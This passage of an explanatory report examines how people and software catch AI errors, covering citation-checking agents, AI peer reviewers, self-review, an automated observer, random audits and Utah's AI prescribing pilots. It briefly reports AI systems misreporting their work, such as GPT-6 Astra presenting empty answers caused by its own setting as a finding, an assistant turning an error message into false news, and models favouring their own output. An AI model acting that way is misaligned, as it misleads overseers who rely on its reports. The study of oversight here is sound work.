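| The page number is wrong | 53% | 4% |

The results in the first two rows leave little room for improvement. The result for unsupported claims is better than the court cases might suggest, but it probably overstates the agent's ability. Liu and colleagues produced most of the unsupported claims by having a language model alter a correct one or by taking answers from older models, and a lawyer's own misreading of a precedent may be harder to spot. The result for page numbers is poor because the official page numbers for many cases are available only in Westlaw and Lexis, and about a fifth of the opinions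 that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

#### How many of the warnings are right

The abstract of the paper gives the GPT-5 agent's hit rate and an F1 score of 55.0%, but not its precision. F1 combines the two (it is their harmonic mean), so anyone can work out the precision from the other numbers:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate ÷ (precision + hit rate)

precision = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (2 × 0.844 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

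The results table in the paper confirms this with 40.8%. Roughly six in ten of the agent's warnings were false.

Liu and colleagues scored passages of text, not citations. A warning counts as correct if the passage it marks contains the planted error or lies within it, so an agent that marks a whole sentence gets full credit even if only one digit in it is wrong. The agent can also mark the name, page and quotation of a single citation separately. The 41% is therefore the share of marked passages that were wrong, and the share of marked citations could be higher or lower.

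Some of the alarms counted as false may also have pointed to real errors. When the researchers rechecked alarms about nonexistent cases, mismatched names and misquotations, they found more than ten slips by the original lawyers, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and corrected their answer key. They did not recheck the alarms about page numbers and unsupported claims in the same way.

A bigger problem for anyone using such an agent is that about a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong. For every 100 wrong citations and roughly 306 correct ones, the GPT-5 agent gave 84 correct warnings and about 122 false ones. That is 0.40 false warnings per correct citation, if the test excerpts had the same mix as the whole collection. Claude Code caught only 62.8% of the errors, but its precision was 76.1%, which works out at 0.06 false warnings per correct citation. The next table shows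 the results for 1,000 citations with fewer errors, assuming both agents' rates stay the same.

| Share of citations that are wrong | GPT-5 agent: warnings | Precision | Claude Code: warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (as in the test) | 509 | 41% | 203 | 76% |
| 5% | 422 | 10% | 93 | 34% |
| 1% | 404 | 2% | 70 | 9% |

In the last row, the GPT-5 agent marks about 400 passages, but only eight contain an error. By contrast, most of the alarms the Toledo refinery operators received were true. A lawyer is unlikely to read the three-hundredth passage carefully, and one who has found nothing in the first fifty will probably switch the agent off.

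The agent that misses more errors would thus be the more useful alarm in ordinary work. In the worked example of the gain formula, a warning paid for itself if it flagged wrong results about 2.3 times as often as correct ones. The ratio is about 2.1 for the GPT-5 agent and nearly 10 for Claude Code. (That example assumed that a person redoes the whole task after each warning. Checking one marked citation takes only minutes, so a worse ratio could still be acceptable before an important filing.)

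#### When the database is incomplete

Many false warnings occurred because agents treated citations missing from the database as nonexistent. The test contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find, often because they used Westlaw's own reference numbers. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, the GPT-5 agent 25% and Claude Code 11%. The GPT-5 agent confirmed 40 of the citations in other ways, for example by finding a later opinion that cited the same case.

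Better access to records would therefore improve the warning even if the models stayed the same. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, that is nearly complete for decisions since 2001. According to one Canadian ruling, a simple search there is enough to check whether a case exists. American litigants who can't afford a commercial subscription have nothing equivalent.

### Formal checks

For some claims, a program can compute the answer instead of looking it up. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, ranging from a small change in a decimal to percentages that add up to more than 100. They then had twelve AI review systems look for the errors.

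In astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 found more errors as a coding agent that could write and run programs than by reading alone. With largely the same instructions, the share it found rose from 79% to 91% for numerical errors and from 55% to 71% for mathematical ones. The sample was small, so the exact gains are uncertain.

Retrieving sources helped too, but only in astrophysics. *Skepthical*, which the researchers built, always reads the cited papers before it judges a citation. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning it found 53%, but three other systems did slightly better, apparently because the models' training already covered that literature. This suggests that forced retrieval is most useful in fields that the models' training covers poorly.

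Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every system on clean copies of the papers, and most had false-positive rates below 10%. Mathematics was the main source of false alarms. A plausible explanation is that a formula has to be translated before software can check it, and the translation can leave out a condition. For example, an author may state that x is positive and write √(x²) = x two pages later. If a language model passes the formula to an algebra program without that condition, the program will correctly report that the equation does not always hold, and the author will get a false warning.

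Proof checkers such as Lean are the strictest tools of this kind. A person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker tests whether every step follows from the rules. Unless it has a bug, it rejects any proof with an invalid step, however persuasive the proof looks to a reader. The rejection makes the failure obvious, as Bainbridge recommended for automatic systems.

A proof checker can check only the statement someone gives it. An engineer could prove that a payroll program applies a tax table exactly as written, and the proof would be sound even if the table was last year's. Mathematicians can usually agree on what a theorem says, and programmers can specify some parts of a system, such as who may open a private page. But nobody knows how to write "this brief represents the client's best argument" in a formal language, and a diagnosis is a claim about a patient's body,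 which the software can't examine.

### Errors that every system misses

A firm could try combining many checkers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured how much this helps by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set of errors was too easy, and the models found nearly all of them. Litvak then made the test harder by also deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

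The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors. The general-purpose models together found 91, and adding two commercial review tools brought the total to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. Without those statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the one that worked. Litvak says a careful human reviewer would ask about the missing statements, but no system flagged their absence.

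The second model in Shin's radiology test did much better with omissions, probably because it had the original description of the scan to compare with the report, while Litvak's systems had only the altered paper. Even that comparison is no guarantee. Litvak cites *AbsenceBench*, a test in which models did badly at naming the passages that someone had removed from a document although they could see both versions. (Shin's omissions were medical emergencies, which are easier to notice than a missing line in a poem or a table.)

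Pooling also produces far more comments to check, which the figure of 93 does not reflect. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors, while the eleven systems in the main comparison together made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper. Many of these must be duplicates, and others may point to real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. A journal editor who received all of them would have the same problem as the Toledo operators. The test also used a language model to decide which comments matched a planted error, with only spot checks by hand.

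#### Models that check their own work

In Litvak's test, different models found different errors, but running the same model three times added nothing. Firms that have one model write a document and then ask it to check the result may therefore miss errors that a different model would find.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared several ways of having Claude Opus 4.6 review its own work. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that the model had written. A review in a fresh session, where the model saw only the finished text, found 27% of the errors with a precision of 32%. A second review within the original conversation found 23% with a precision of 21%, so repeating the review there mainly produced more false alarms. However, a single review in the original conversation did about as well as the fresh one, so the study does not show that a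 fresh session is better for a first check. All these rates are low, perhaps partly because Song matched comments to errors by line number and keywords, which can miss valid comments.

One cause may be that models treat their own text differently from other text. Song cites a study in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when the text appeared to come from someone else. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%. The models did not reason before answering, and newer ones may do better.

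More capable models still seem to rate their own work too highly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which the more advanced ones were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more so.

Even after an employee takes over and rewrites a poor AI draft, if the firm uses the same model to compare the two versions, the model may rate the draft higher. Favoring one version is a different problem from failing to find errors, but a firm that uses a model as its judge could have both.

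Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own employees' tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its staff. In an earlier round of the tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a model misread a clear warning. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented the empty answers as a key finding about what those models could do, much as Wu's assistant had turned an error message into news about a platform crisis.

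### An automated observer in daily use

Most of these tests use planted errors and last only as long as the experiment. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) reports how an alarm that Wu later built into the same personal assistant performed over several weeks. People reading the assistant's messages had noticed about 70% of its silent failures, and Wu tried to have software do some of that reading.

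The observer reads the assistant's output every morning. It first applies five fixed rules, each based on a past incident. One looks for error codes in text meant for the user, and another for the same filler sentence repeated three or more times. A language model reads the text only if a rule fires, and it then checks whether something is wrong. The model must quote its evidence, and the program discards any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the text.

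Wu tested the rules on six outputs from past failures, four clean outputs, and four false outputs of kinds that no rule covered.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Known kinds of failure | 6 of 6 flagged |
| Clean outputs | 0 of 4 flagged |
| New kinds of failure | 0 of 4 flagged |

The first row mainly shows that the rules do what Wu wrote them to do. Four clean outputs are too few to tell us much about false alarms, since a detector that wrongly flagged half of all clean texts would still pass four in a row about one time in 16. The last row is the most informative. One of the new cases was an invented report that a conference had accepted a paper, which contains no error code or odd phrase for a rule to match. The language model might have caught it, but it reads only what the rules have already flagged.

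The observer software reads messages, so it would miss most of the assistant's failures. Of 24 past incidents, 16 produced no text for the user, for instance because a program had stopped running or a job was missing from the schedule. The software could have fully detected only three.

#### Quiet alarms and repeated false ones

On its first day, the observer wrongly flagged a star-rating field used by about ten sources as repeated filler. Wu was running it in a trial mode, where its warnings had no effect, and fixed the rule the same day. Otherwise, the false alarm would have come back every morning. A person who dismisses one false warning a day for a month will probably dismiss the first true one too, especially if it looks similar.

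After that, the observer raised no alarms in 26 days of trial and 12 days of regular operation. Wu reports the precision as undefined because there were no warnings to count, as planned beforehand. Nobody noticed a relevant failure in those 12 days either. There may have been no failures to find, or the observer may have missed one that people also missed. The absence of alarms does show that the observer did not become a nuisance.

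#### When the checker fails

The observer itself failed silently ten times during its development. For five days it looked in the wrong place for its list of jobs and read the output of only three, all switched off, while its log recorded success. Another time, it read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact document and reported that the document ended mid-word. For about two months, its automated tests added invented failures to its results file. On the day Wu put it into regular operation, it reported that its verdicts affected the assistant's quality score, but the program added the verdicts only after it had prepared the scoring.

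The observer caught none of the ten incidents in normal operation, although one of its comments gave a person a useful hint in the first case. People found the incidents by tracing data, auditing the code and reading the observer's reports with suspicion. As with Wu's earlier paper, the evidence comes from one system, and Claude helped to build the observer, judge the incidents and draft the text.

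Liu and colleagues' citation agent shows how a checker's silent failure would look to a lawyer. In more than a third of its misses, the GPT-5 agent used up its 30 steps before verifying the citation. In nearly another third, it returned its answer in the wrong format, stopped early or overlooked part of the text. The scoring does not distinguish these misses from citations that the agent checked and found correct. The excerpts typically contained two citations, while the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000, so the step limit would be a much larger problem in practice. A better design would report "not checked" separately from "no problem found", so that the user can see when the checker has failed.

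Errors in testing a checker can be just as hard to see. When Song reused the records of the review experiment, 92% of the comments in one run turned out to appear word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could no longer confirm that the comments came from the model and excluded the run. This removed two of the three advantages that the first version of the paper had claimed for fresh sessions.

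Wu's best safeguard is a test for each rule that switches the rule off and confirms that the past failure it was written for is no longer flagged. If the failure is still flagged, or was never flagged even with the rule on, the rule is not what catches it. Wu introduced tests of this kind after discovering that 67 checks elsewhere in the system had been executing empty text for months, and so could never have failed. A firm could similarly insert a known fake citation into a brief before its checker reads it. That would reveal within a day that the checker had stopped working, but it would not reveal that the checker had never been able to recognise a misread precedent.

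## Manual work started by schedule or sample instead of by warning

A firm that gets no reliable warnings can still decide in advance when people will work by hand. A calendar or a random draw is a poor way to decide whether a person should take over a particular item, because it is unrelated to whether that item is wrong. These arrangements mostly give the firm a measurement it otherwise lacks.

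| Arrangement | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Redo a random sample by hand and compare | How often the AI is wrong | Manual work on items that are mostly correct |
| Answer before seeing the AI's answer | A disagreement about a particular item | Manual work on every item |
| Plant known errors | How many errors reviewers catch | Reviewers' time and some of their trust |
| Work without AI on set days | Whether people can still do the job | The AI's speed and accuracy on those days |

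### What a random sample can show

Suppose a firm redoes n randomly chosen items and finds no AI errors among them. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. After 100 clean items, that limit is about 3%. The next table shows how likely a sample is to come out clean even when the AI makes mistakes.

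| True error rate | No errors in 50 items | No errors in 100 items | No errors in 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

An AI that gets one item in a hundred wrong has a 37% chance of showing no errors in an audit of 100 items. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items with no errors, so a better AI takes more manual work to verify. The sample also has to be random, which rules out checking the first five items every Monday. It describes only the period it came from, so if the supplier changes the model the next day, the firm has to start again.

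Sampling misses most individual errors. If 40 of 1,000 results are wrong and people redo 100 chosen at random, they will find about four of the errors and miss the other 36. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone uses data on many outputs to retrain, redesign or restrict the system. Random audits are a form of systemic oversight and are useful only if the firm acts on the results, for example by searching its older files for the same kind of mistake.

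Audits can also measure the error rate for each kind of task, which a firm needs to make selective takeover worthwhile, but a simple random sample does this badly. If an error-prone kind of task makes up a tenth of the work, 100 random items will include only about ten examples. Two errors in ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. A firm that suspects a kind of task is error-prone should draw a separate, larger sample of it.

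### Why redoing an item differs from reviewing it

An auditor could save time by reading the AI's result and approving it, but this measures only the errors the auditor notices. If reviewers recognise only 45% of the errors, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did, 100 approvals in a row put the error rate below about 6.7%, not the 3% that would apply if they recognised every error. The firm usually doesn't know what share of errors its reviewers recognise.

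Seeing the AI's answer also changes the auditor's own. In *AI Knows Best?*, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions gave the wrong answer significantly more often than people who didn't. The British breast-screening readers showed the same effect, finding most of the missed cancers only when they worked without AI prompts.

AI agents work in many steps, so a reviewer who starts from the finished result may also accept an early mistake without noticing it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to trace the errors in 95 failed runs. People checked its work only by comparing it with existing labels for when the decisive mistake occurred. The typical error entered about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. An auditor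 who can't redo the whole task should therefore at least start from the original request and read the record of the run.

Redoing the work is an imperfect check because people make mistakes too. In the worked example of the gain formula, the AI gets 4 of 100 items wrong, and a person working alone gets three of those right but gets about five of the other 96 wrong. They therefore disagree on about eight items, and the AI is right on about five of them. If the firm counts every disagreement as an AI error, its estimate of the AI's error rate will be about double the true rate. Someone else has to settle the disagreements, preferably without knowing which answer came from the AI. Any item that both got wrong in the same way will still count as correct.

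### Utah's AI prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physicians check the prescriptions in three stages. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. From then on, physicians check only a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a fixed set of skin treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

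The company's own description differs slightly. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes it as saying that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage. The company says the last stage covers 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or is escalated to a physician. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

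These conditions are weaker than they sound. A system that physicians would disagree with 8% of the time still has about an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 prescriptions. Finding no serious adverse events among 500 patients shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.6%. Serious harm from an acne cream should be much rarer than that, so this condition would stop only a very dangerous system.

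Physicians can also agree with the AI when it is wrong. In the first stage, they approve a prescription the AI has already written. They may work independently of each other, but neither account describes them choosing a treatment before they see the AI's. The company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real-world cases, but some of that agreement may have been deference.

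An older Utah pilot shows another way agreement figures can make a system look better than it is. The company Doctronic uses AI there to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. A second physician reviewed the rest, and in 97% of all cases at least one physician approved. The second physician must therefore have sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disputed cases. Because the second physician saw only those cases, this procedure could only raise the agreement figure. Physicians who overturn so many of their colleagues' objections might also overturn some of their approvals. The state has begun an independent review.

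A third pilot has stricter limits. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, to reach more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which physicians review before the prescriptions go out. On the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards, agreement must exceed 99%. A system with a true disagreement rate of 2% has about a 44% chance of passing the first test but less than a 1% chance of passing the second. The second test is much more likely to catch such a system, but only after its prescriptions have reached the pharmacy.

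Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that in staged pilots, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Suppose that in the acne pilot's last stage, the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. A 10% sample will contain one of the ten on average, and none in about one month out of three. Patients may report some of the errors the sample misses, because they can see their own skin and message a physician. But a patient whose cream doesn't help may just stop using it.

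The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that in primary care, a covering clinician often approves prescription renewals from a queue, with limited attention to each patient's recent tests, though it concedes that precise national data are scarce. If that description is right, human review of every renewal is already partly a formality. Carefully reviewing a tenth of them might find more problems, but it would leave the other nine tenths unexamined.

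### Answering before the AI does

Of these arrangements, having a person commit to an answer before seeing the AI's comes closest to providing a warning, because a disagreement shows which specific item needs another look.

A recorded first answer also shows how much people defer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice does the same for numbers:

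weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If a valuer first estimates a house at $400,000, the AI estimates $500,000 and the valuer settles on $475,000, the weight is 0.75 because the valuer moved three-quarters of the way to the AI's figure. Without the valuer's first estimate, nobody could tell whether the valuer deferred to the AI or reached $475,000 alone. In the Spanish consultations, many apparent cases of deference were mistakes the doctor made independently.

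The evidence that answering first improves decisions is mixed. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people so that they think before accepting an AI's suggestion. One asked people to decide before seeing the suggestion. Together, the designs reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations of the AI's suggestions did.

Whether clinicians saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own made no clear difference to their diagnostic scores. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who used AI outscored those with conventional resources by 9.9 percentage points when the AI gave the first opinion and by 6.8 when it gave the second. The difference of about 3 points could easily be chance (p = 0.22). This is compatible with the earlier experiment. If the AI is usually right, deferring to it raises the average score,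 and the benefit of answering first should appear mainly in the cases where the AI is wrong.

People may also change their first answer after seeing the AI's. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared five physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's with six who worked alongside the AI from the start. The first group converged strongly on the AI's view once they saw it. The groups were tiny, and much of the convergence was agreement on correct diagnoses. Still, a firm that keeps only the final answer would have no record of the initial disagreement, so the software should store the first answer where nobody can edit it.

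The AI also has to answer without seeing the person's view, because a doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" is not getting an independent second opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 configurations of eight models 61 difficult published cases, with and without a clinician's notes. At least three of the model's diagnoses matched the expert clinician's list in 65.8% of runs when the model worked alone and in 93.5% when it had seen the list, despite instructions to do its own analysis. When misleading notes left out the true diagnosis, models included that diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 for GPT-4o, an old model.

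The main drawback is that people dislike having to think first. *To Trust or to Think* found a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they trusted and preferred it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) likewise cites earlier research in which users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. In the 2021 experiment, the people who benefited most were also those who enjoy demanding thought, and they are perhaps not the employees a firm is most concerned about. Even when software hides the AI's answer until the user enters something, a hurried user can type the first thing that comes to mind.

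### Two independent readers

Britain's breast-screening programme applies a similar idea to every patient. Two readers examine each mammogram, and if they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) studied this in about 1.2 million women. The two readers disagreed in about 3.5% of cases, so few needed a third opinion. In the trial, having the second reader go through each batch in reverse, so that the two would not be tired at the same point, made no difference to the number of cancers found.

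An office could use the AI and a person as two readers. In the worked example, doing all 1,000 items by hand and using the person's answers lost 3,800. Comparing the person's answers with the AI's gives a very different result.

| | Items |
|---|---|
| AI wrong, person right | 30 |
| AI right, person wrong | 48 |
| Both wrong (in the same way, at worst) | 10 |
| Both right | 912 |

Someone has to settle 78 disagreements. If that person always chooses correctly, 10 errors remain instead of 40, which saves 3,000. The manual work costs 2,000 and settling the disagreements another 156, so the firm gains about 840. The manual work is therefore worth doing when its results are compared with the AI's, even though it did harm when it replaced the AI.

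The gain depends on how often the person who settles the disagreements chooses correctly. Each wrong choice costs 100, so the arrangement breaks even only if about 89% of the choices are right. The arrangement also uses all the labour the AI was supposed to save, so it suits cancer screening better than routine correspondence. A firm that can't afford it for everything can apply it to a random tenth of its work, which yields a tenth of the gain and also serves as its random audit.

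### Planted errors

Airports face an extreme case of rare errors, since almost no bag contains a bomb. Their X-ray machines therefore use threat image projection, which occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag. When the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. It also records any threat the screener misses. This gives the airport a hit rate for each screener, which it could not get from real bombs.

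Laboratory research explains why the planted images might also help screeners find real threats. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback kept people more willing to report a target during later stretches when targets were rare. They missed fewer targets mainly because of this willingness, not because they had become better at spotting them, so false alarms are likely to rise too.

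A firm can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors its reviewers missed. Suppose it hides 20 errors in a month's AI drafts, and reviewers catch eight of them along with 12 real ones. If they also caught 40% of the real errors, there were about 30, and about 18 are still in the drafts. The estimate depends on planted errors being about as hard to catch as real ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of programmers who fixed a hidden defect ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the defect. A firm that plants invented citations, which are easy to catch, will greatly underestimate how many misread precedents its reviewers miss. Small samples add to the uncertainty. A reviewer who catches nine of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 23% to 68%.

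Bainbridge knew that a higher rate of signals helps people stay vigilant, but she warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because the operator would then stop trusting it. Her objection applies less to airport screening, where a planted weapon seems to come from a passenger and gives the screener no reason to distrust the X-ray machine. But an error planted in an AI's draft looks like the AI's own failure, and a reviewer who finds many such errors may start redoing work that was fine.

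The gain formula shows how much added distrust would cancel the benefit of planting errors. Suppose planted errors raise a reviewer's hit rate from 45% to 60%. In the worked example, this is worth about 440 per 1,000 items. Each additional percentage point of false alarms subtracts about 67, so planting stops being worthwhile once the false-alarm rate has risen by more than about 6.5 points. Telling reviewers promptly which errors were artificial should limit the distrust, since they can then judge the AI by its real mistakes. It also gives them the kind of feedback that preceded a large improvement in the programming experiment. These studies did not test whether reviewers keep artificial and real errors apart in practice.

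The firm also has to remove every planted error. At an airport, the artificial weapon disappears from the screen. Software would have to remove a false dosage from a draft medical note before anyone could sign the note, even if the reviewer had missed the error. This can go wrong. For about two months, the automated tests for Wu's assistant added invented failures to a results file. A safer method is to plant errors only in copies of finished work, but reviewers who recognise the copies may try harder on them than on real work.

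### Days without AI

Bainbridge suggested having operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. An office can do this more easily than a refinery by switching off its AI tools for a day each month. The office would learn whether people can still do the work and how long it takes them, but not which of the AI's results were wrong on the other days.

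It is doubtful that regular days without AI preserve skill. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study already had such days, and if the tool caused the fall in their detection rate, those days did not prevent it. The study did not assign doctors to different amounts of work without AI, so it doesn't show how much would be enough. The days without AI were still useful for measurement, because nobody would have noticed the decline without them.

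The loss from manual work is easier to estimate. In the worked example, a skilled reviewer adds 1,416 per 1,000 items, while one whose abilities to notice and repair errors have both declined by a third adds 432. If people do 5% of the items by hand, about one working day a month, those 50 items lose 190 compared with accepting the AI's results, and the firm also gives up the benefit of reviewing them. The firm still gains about 1,155 if the practice fully preserves the reviewer's skill, and it comes out ahead if the practice prevents at least 23% of the decline in the reviewer's value. That threshold is low, but people have to be willing to keep to the schedule, and a day of slower work is easy to cancel when a deadline is close.
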